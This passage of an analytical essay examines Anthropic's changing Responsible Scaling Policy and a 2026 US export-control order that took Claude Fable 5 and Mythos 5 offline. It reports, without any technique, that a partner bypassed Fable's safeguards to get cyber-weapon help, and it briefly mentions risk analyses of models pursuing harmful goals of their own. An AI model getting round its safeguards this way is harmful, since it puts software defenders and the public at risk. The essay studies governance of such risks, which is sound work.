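The tests also had to leave a sixfold margin, meaning that if a model passed, even one trained with six times as much effective compute should stay below the threshold. The next test was due when effective compute had grown fourfold, so Anthropic should not cross the threshold without noticing.

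In October 2024 Anthropic admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, because nobody knew how to predict that margin with confidence. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. The missing margin was more serious than the delay, because without the margin a model could cross the threshold between tests.

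In the same month, Anthropic turned the autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would receive more tests but would no longer automatically need ASL-3 safeguards. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had concluded that the level of autonomy it first chose did not warrant those safeguards. This may well have been an honest correction, since Anthropic had set the original threshold before it understood the danger well, and the log records no model that had reached it. But Anthropic was changing its own rule, and it would have had to pay for the safeguards that the rule required.

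### Safeguards before a finding

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. The relevant threshold was a model's ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models had crossed this threshold. It said it could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4, but it had not determined that the model had crossed it.

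Applying safeguards before a finding was consistent with the if-then commitment, because Anthropic had changed the trigger in October 2024. The company no longer relied on tests specified in advance, and instead had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it was too uncertain about the model's abilities to make that case, it had to apply the safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold.

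Under the 2023 text, the same decision would have been a voluntary step beyond the policy's requirements. The policy would also have allowed it, since those requirements were minimums, but outsiders could not have predicted it from the text.

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, and excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers whom ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the model's restrictions, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model hardly affected that danger. The argument is reasonable for this particular threat, but because the change came so close to the release, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had adjusted the standard to the danger or to the security it had managed to build.

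In February 2026 Anthropic again met a requirement of its policy without finding that the requirement applied. Once a model could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, the policy required an analysis of the risk that the model might pursue harmful goals of its own. The company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, though it said that ruling out the capability required judgments "more subjective than we would like", and it published the analysis anyway.

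Uncertain evidence can justify these measures without justifying a pause, because an unnecessary pause does much more harm. Suppose a missed danger would do 99 units of harm. If unnecessary safeguards do 1 unit, the threshold formula from the introduction favors using them when the probability of danger is above 1%. If an unnecessary pause does 33 units, pausing is worthwhile only when that probability is above 33/(33 + 99), or 25%. Anthropic could apply ASL-3 whenever it was in doubt, but pausing whenever it was in doubt might have stopped its business for long periods.

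### What version 3.0 put in place of the pause

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the analysis of Claude Opus 4.6. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

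The policy still includes a duty to delay, in an appendix, under conditions that depend on competitors. The duty applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Yes, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
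| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Yes, until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | No, but it must make a significant effort to match it |

Neither duty to delay applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, although that is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop if a rival had already released a comparable model. The appendix lifts the duties earlier, once a rival is likely to develop such a model soon.

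The conditions also shifted the burden of proof. The previous version required Anthropic to add safeguards if it could not show that a model was safe enough, whereas version 3.0 imposes no duty to delay unless the company has "clear evidence" about its lead or "strong evidence" about its rivals' precautions. The duty covers only models that speed up AI research, so a model that could help design a new biological weapon would not trigger it, however far ahead Anthropic was. For such a model, the company promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and apply them to more uses.

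The earlier promise already had an exception, which version 3.0 made the normal case. The versions in force from October 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent measures, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

### Roadmaps, reports and amendments

In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists what it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments", and grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal system for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a program that pays people to find such weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October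 2026, almost three months early. Although Anthropic did the grading, the comparison gave the goal a definite test. A goal that it completed in April, to launch several ambitious security research projects, was much easier to meet because the projects did not have to succeed.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which has to explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers changes to the policy and includes Claude's review of one of its risk assessments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that replaced the pause, which is that rivals' models make Anthropic's own contribution to the danger small, they need approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit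 Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

Outside reviewers have less power and cannot stop a release. Anthropic must commission an external review if the trust requests one, or if a report on a highly capable model omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they normally publish their criticisms.

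The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without advance notice. It amended version 3.0 four times within 134 days. In April it gave the trust power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it reduced the number of employees entitled to see the complete Risk Reports from all those with regular clearance to at least 200. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest public version.

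### A threshold that kept moving

Three of the five texts from 2026 define the threshold for AI research differently. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either overall AI progress or researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic said it meant overall progress, which is harder to double.

In Anthropic's example, a developer in a normal year uses three times as much computation as before and uses it three times as efficiently, which multiplies effective compute by 9. Two normal years of progress in one year would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. Researchers who work twice as fast may fall well short of that, because they still have to wait for experiments and chips.

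Version 3.4 narrowed the definition again. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if overall progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. If progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI tools, and the tools kept it at the usual rate, they would have doubled it without crossing the threshold. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue at the same pace. This makes sense if the main fear is runaway acceleration, but it allows a company to become heavily dependent on AI for its research before the rule applies. Anthropic says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

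By November 2026 the company may have crossed even this threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that Anthropic had revised its filing for a stock market listing, which now said that the company "has met" its threshold for accelerated AI research instead of "may imminently meet" it. Techkoll also relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Both claims need confirmation, because Techkoll, a Swedish site where AI writes the articles and an editor checks them, took them from other sources.

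Better evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI assistance explained much of the change, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That is close to the threshold but doesn't establish whether it has been met, because well-specified tasks are only part of what Anthropic's definition covers.

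Even after crossing the threshold, Anthropic must delay only if it also has the evidence about competitors that the appendix requires.

### Would pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its main argument for dropping the promise to pause was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If only the careful companies stopped, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models.

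This argument depends on how much activity moves to rivals and how much more dangerous they are. Let d be the share of a paused developer's work that rivals take over, and let k be how many times as risky that work is when rivals do it. The pause removes one unit of risk and adds dk units, so it makes the world safer if dk is less than 1. If rivals are twice as dangerous, for example, the pause increases total risk when they take over 60% of the work (dk = 1.2) and reduces it when they take over 30% (dk = 0.6).

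Version 3.0 contains no estimate of either number. The share d probably grows with the length of the pause, because customers can wait a few weeks more easily than a year. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger against an open-ended pause than against a short one, and Anthropic could have promised a pause with a maximum length.

Anthropic's other reason was that thresholds had proved hard to measure. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reported the company's explanation that models had come close to critical levels, but no test showed whether they had passed them. In biology, the tests could neither exclude a high risk nor demonstrate one. This is a good reason to stop using sharp thresholds to persuade governments and competitors to act, but a weaker reason to abandon the pause, because a policy can specify what happens when a measurement is unclear,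 as Anthropic's did from 2024. Version 3.0 also requires the company to assess what systems its competitors are about to build and how well they can defend the safety of those systems. This is harder to measure, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to do so.

### What a withdrawn promise is worth

In its argument, Anthropic counts only the effects a pause would have once it began. Kydland and Prescott's work on time inconsistency implies that expecting a pause also affects other people's earlier decisions. Anthropic says that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that people had relied on the company's promises, and that breaking them would make it harder for AI developers and governments to trust one another. By 2026 Anthropic had already received many of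 the benefits of promising to pause, and the day when it might have to do so was approaching, which is the pattern that time inconsistency predicts.

However, there is little sign that the promise led rivals to postpone their riskiest projects, which is the effect assumed in the introduction's payoff table. A rival gives up far less by publishing a framework than by holding back a model. If no rival held back in the expectation that Anthropic would pause, withdrawing the promise did less harm than the table suggests.

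Anthropic may also have learned something. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change within the company, considers the original strategy of specific commitments a mistake. He was not at Anthropic when it made them. But Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that rivals would probably keep going, and it could have made its promise to pause conditional on their actions from the start. The people who relied on the promise would then have known its limits.

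Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the promise. In a later post, he called version 3.0 a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time and outsiders can only trust the company's judgment. Such critics are right about the pause, but they go too far if they mean that nothing in the policy gives assurance. Anthropic did build the ASL-3 safeguards and has kept them in place despite some burden to itself.

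Anthropic's actions in November 2026 complicate the argument further. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and had moved the start of its next training run from November to January. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported that the company had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were too weak, and was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days before using its newest models to develop more powerful ones.

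In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to hold back a model until its safeguards were ready. The training delay went further, since Amodei said it was not a response to any specific incident or concern. It also appears to have been voluntary. Amodei described American developers as rarely more than a few months apart, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic had the clear lead that would have triggered its duty to delay. In April the company had added a reminder to its policy that it may also pause in other circumstances.

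So Anthropic was willing to delay without having promised to, at least for six weeks. The delay is evidence about its intentions, but nobody could have predicted it from the company's policy, and rivals could not have planned around it. Its end date is also uncertain, because Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Amodei called the launch delays costly, yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of his essay. Investors may have thought that safer models would earn more in the long run, or they may have been reacting to something else. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates whom the company had once counted as allies. Any damage the withdrawn promise did to Anthropic's reputation had not kept investors away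 eleven days earlier, when the company raised $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record.

### Enforcing a promise from outside

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how two American states have turned developers' safety frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes a similar duty.

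These laws do not specify what a framework must promise about pausing. Under SB 53, a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company that would lose more than that by pausing could pay the fine, but amending its framework would be cheaper. Anthropic also says it deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the law may not bind it to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

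An enforcer would also need thresholds that it can compare and check. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage important work and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does have a threshold for cyberattacks. The EU's code of practice covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation too, and asks developers to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and estimate when their models will pass it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. The same model could therefore trigger strict measures at one company and none at another.

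Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, cite research that found substantial differences between developers' thresholds and no reliable way to confirm that a model had crossed one. They want governments to harmonise, verify and enforce developers' safety commitments, because commercial pressure tends to make developers abandon voluntary restraint. Their study assesses what governments could do in a crisis, so it does not test whether enforcement would work.

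### Notice periods and promises that depend on rivals

Advance notice would be simpler to introduce. Anthropic could promise that any amendment that weakens a safeguard will take effect only after six months, while stricter amendments apply at once. If a model were approaching a threshold, the company would then probably be unable to weaken the rule in time. This adapts Kydland and Prescott's suggestion that new policies should take effect after a delay. But somebody would have to decide which amendments count as weaker. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic made its threshold for novel biological weapons looser in one way and stricter in another. A model now has to be able to replace scarce experts, not just significantly help an attacker, which makes the threshold harder to meet. But the weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, rather than far worse, which makes it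 easier to meet.

A promise to pause if competitors do avoids the objection to pausing alone, because the developer loses nothing to them by keeping it. But Anthropic's version requires strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model, which becomes harder to obtain as the number of such competitors grows. If there are five, and each has an independent 80% chance of taking adequate precautions, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A promise to match most competitors, or those with the largest market share, would apply more often but could apply even when one of the others was careless.

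Promises to match careful rivals would be more useful if companies had better information about those rivals. In his November essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and for outside evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. METR's review of Anthropic's data showed that outsiders can learn things that no published test would reveal. But METR needed an invitation, and if even one competitor refuses a similar review, Anthropic may lack the evidence it needs to keep its promise.

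## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment showed its risks to be unacceptable. He also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions and political favoritism, as Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls were designed to regulate the movement of goods, software and technical information across borders.

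Both products run on the same model, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A report of a jailbreak (or bypass), a technique for getting around such safeguards, led to the order.

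### Eighteen days of controls

The table draws mainly on Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary testing of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter and disables both models that night |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
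| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. He required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any foreign national, wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report.

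Anthropic could still have served American citizens and permanent residents inside the United States, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. When Italy blocked ChatGPT, OpenAI only had to estimate where its users were. Nationality is harder to determine than location, because a foreign engineer in San Francisco looks the same online as an American one. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, said that customers do not state their nationality when they register.

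The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could deny access to the model to some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### The "is informed" letter

Export controls usually work through public rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes lists of controlled items and destinations, so an exporter can look up whether it needs a licence. BIS can instead send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on that company without public notice or comment. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Public restrictions often follow, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

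One of the two legal provisions Lutnick cited was section 744.22 of the export regulations, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The section lets BIS require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be used for military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It defines this use as developing, operating, repairing or otherwise working on military items that support an intelligence or reconnaissance unit of the armed forces.

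Lutnick's requirement covered every nationality, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve a Canadian programmer as well as a Russian intelligence officer. The law firm Mayer Brown accepted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. BIS could reply that an online account reveals too little about its owner to distinguish the programmer from the officer. This argument has some merit, but it would justify worldwide controls on almost any powerful online service.

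Under the same section, BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but it had a better chance of persuading the department to withdraw the requirement.

The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". In the text reproduced by LegalFix, these controls apply to technology identified under the section's first subsection. That subsection, in the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, describes an identification process that involves the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State and includes a public comment period. Congress thus combined a slow process for identifying technologies with a fast way to control them. If the department never completed that process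 for models like Fable, its use of interim controls is hard to defend.

### The dispute over hosted models

People use Fable by sending text over the internet to a server, which sends back an answer. The model's weights stay on the server. Lawyers disagree about whether anything in this exchange is an export.

Rozenshtein argued that the weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on the weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff but not its customers.

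The model's answers do reach users. The export regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use other items, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Rozenshtein thought this was arguable. But according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help make.

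The third possibility is that access to the running model is an export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law can treat this as a "deemed export" to the person's home country. But BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. It had also concluded in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies widely relied on those opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

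The department's best counterargument concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from object code, the version a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this with great effort, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports.

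In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both took the bill as a sign that existing law did not cover it. The bill alone is weak evidence, because legislators sometimes write a power into law to settle doubt about whether it already exists. The advisory opinions are stronger evidence because they are BIS's own reading of its rules. Fuller wanted officials to follow the law as they had announced it, but the department appears to have abandoned its published reading in a private letter.

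### Two accounts of the bypass

Rozenshtein reports the fullest version of the government's account, which came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious bypass of Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon operable. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the department used export controls as a last resort. The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power.

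Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the evening of the order, said that the bypass was narrow and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. It also said that the bypass had revealed a few minor, already known software weaknesses, which other public models could find too. Anthropic later tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same weaknesses. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a weakness, and Anthropic said that every other model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

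The two sides therefore disagree about how serious the bypass was. It's less clear whether they disagree about what happened before the letter, because Anthropic doesn't confirm or deny in either of its posts that officials first asked it to repair or withdraw Fable. If officials did ask, the company had a chance to avoid the order. Otherwise, the government took a drastic step without trying a milder one.

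Both accounts might also be honest. An official who heard that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards could reasonably fear that the public now had access to Mythos-level hacking skills. Only a comparison with other models would show that the bypass added little. Anthropic had made at least a rough comparison by the evening of 12 June, so the government could probably have requested one without losing much time.

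Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, especially as it had recently filed for a stock market listing. An earlier dispute also raised questions about the government's motives. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company insisted on contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it had never before done to an American company.

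Two courts later disagreed about that designation. A federal judge in California found that it was retaliation for public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reported the ruling on 28 August. A divided appeals court panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither ruling concerned the June order, but because Commerce published no criteria, outsiders could not tell whether the same hostility had influenced that order.

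### For and against speed and secrecy

If the bypass had been as serious as Sacks described, attackers could have used Fable against any software that defenders had not yet repaired, and each additional day it stayed online would have given them more opportunities. Public rulemaking takes months. Attackers would have learned from even a week's notice that a valuable weakness existed and how long they had to find it.

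Secrecy has further advantages. A company that finds a flaw in a partner's model may be more willing to report it in confidence. The government may rely on classified tests that would lose their value if developers knew the questions. A private letter is also easy to withdraw, and Mayer Brown noted that the government can still write more precise rules after first acting by letter.

These are good reasons to hide the technique, but they don't explain why the letter gave no specifics to Anthropic, the company best placed to repair the weakness. A security expert had publicly described the technique by 15 June anyway, and Bloomberg published the letter a day later. Lutnick could have told the public what kind of danger he feared and how he would decide when it had passed, without helping an attacker.

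The order was also poorly matched to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital's security team lost access.

Other models' abilities also weaken the case for urgency. If attackers could get 90% of the same help elsewhere, withdrawing Fable would prevent only a tenth of the harm. The introduction's 1% threshold, which assumes a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, would then rise to 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%. The order may still have been right, because officials may have put the probability higher than that. But they needed to know what other models could do to judge whether withdrawing Fable was worthwhile.

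An expiry date would have constrained the government little. With a limit of ten business days, like the SEC's, Lutnick's letter would have expired on 29 June, one day before he withdrew the controls.

### Security experts, Congress and customers respond

On 14 June more than 100 security specialists published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* later reported that the letter had more than 120 signatories, who also wanted a new process for assessing AI risks. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised the letter.

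The signatories argued, according to *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026), that Anthropic's new models were good at finding and exploiting software flaws but not "uniquely good" at it, and that defenders already used other models, including freely downloadable ones, for the same work. They concluded that withdrawing the best tools would hurt defenders while rivals, particularly in China, continued to improve theirs. The signatories knew the work well, but many also used such models, and they had not seen the government's evaluation.

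One signatory, Katie Moussouris, had reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She thought the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make Fable less useful for defense. But within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Moussouris therefore seems to have been too pessimistic about fixing this particular weakness, but right that a fix would make Fable less useful.

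Kahn also relayed a report, based on one unnamed source, that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom officials regarded as a political opponent, may have worsened tensions and helped bring about the controls. If the report is true, officials gave weight to something unrelated to how dangerous the model was.

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the finding of military-intelligence risk, whether the department had tested other models by the same standard, and whether it had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem. They also asked who could restore access and by what criteria. They requested answers by 26 June, but no reply appears to be public.

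Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, answered some of these questions at a House committee hearing. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said that "is informed" letters did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He refused to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House and said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

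His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have changed its mind, or it may have thought that even strong safeguards had one dangerous gap, but nobody outside the government can tell without a published evaluation.

Kessler's testimony also covered only the review that State, Defense and Energy carry out for licence applications. His answer did not establish whether the department had followed the separate process for identifying emerging technologies under § 4817.

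Foreign governments had no part in the decision, although their cyber defenders lost access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described uncertainty among allies whose cyber capabilities had suffered. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The R Street Institute expected other countries to conclude that depending on American models was a strategic risk and to develop their own.

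The only known legal challenge came from a customer, Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian programmers in Canada. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, claiming that the loss of Fable threatened its survival, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers and that Fable's answers were informational materials, which Congress has exempted from some economic sanctions.

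Legion dropped the case after the department withdrew the controls, Sawicki reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). As a result, no court ruled on whether access to a hosted model is an export, and the department can make the same argument again. A short emergency measure does less damage than a long one, but it can end before a court reviews it.

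### The voluntary framework of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that offered developers a gentler procedure. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a framework with these steps:

1. Officials develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities.
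2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners receive early access.

According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. In *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026), Cameron saw even this voluntary scheme as a major departure from the administration's hands-off approach.

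Section 3(c) of the executive order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The R Street Institute concluded that Lutnick's letter imposed exactly the regime the president had disclaimed. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but the letter is legally compatible with section 3(c) because section 5 leaves the agencies' existing powers intact and Lutnick relied on an older statute. A developer that read only the sentence about licensing would have wrongly thought itself safe from such a letter.

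The two measures also affect each other. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has tools to restrict models if they do not follow the voluntary route. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had already observed that the framework was voluntary in form but came with substantial government machinery.

Such a threat encourages cooperation only if cooperating makes a shutdown less likely. Suppose a developer would lose 100 from a shutdown and 5 from giving the government early access. If early access reduces the chance of a shutdown from 10% to 2%, it lowers the developer's expected loss from a shutdown by 8, so cooperating is worthwhile. If the chance falls only to 8%, the expected loss falls by 2 and the developer does better to refuse. More frequent shutdowns would not by themselves encourage cooperation, because a reduction from 30% to 28% also lowers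 the expected loss by only 2.

Anthropic's experience may discourage other developers from cooperating. The company says it tested Fable's safeguards with the US government in the weeks before release, but the government still forced it to withdraw the model three days after launch. One case can't show how much protection cooperation provides, and the framework did not yet exist. But Kessler's threat would be more persuasive if the government had also stated what a cooperative developer can expect in return.

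### The request to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through an informal version of the new procedure the same month. It showed the government its next models, GPT-5.6, and at the government's request released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 26 June, OpenAI called this a short-term step and said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

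The request did much less damage than the order. Nobody relied on GPT-5.6 for their work yet, so the slower release disappointed customers but didn't disrupt them. Officials could also examine the model before the public had it, whereas they acted on Fable after its release, in response to a third party's report.

The request was harder to challenge than an order, however, because a company that agrees to a request has nothing to contest in court. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it made its decision two weeks after watching the government take a rival's models offline. The government had also not published any test that GPT-5.6 had failed or would have to pass.

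### How the controls ended

Lutnick eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June he wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were in place for Mythos 5. A list attached to his letter named the organisations that could use the model again, and he exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that about 100 organisations regained access.

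Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned before Fable 5. This sequence makes sense if the main worry was use by anonymous members of the public, because the department knew who would be using Mythos.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His explanation, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", but he did not publish that evaluation. Engadget relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them.

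Anthropic gave more detail, saying it had trained the new classifier and promised to give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation, so it is hard to tell which ones the department had demanded.

In another post Lutnick said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". When a government approves a model before its return, it is using a power very close to licensing, whatever term the executive order uses. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a fragile truce.

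The seven questions from the introduction show how much of the decision remains unexplained.

| Question | Known | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|
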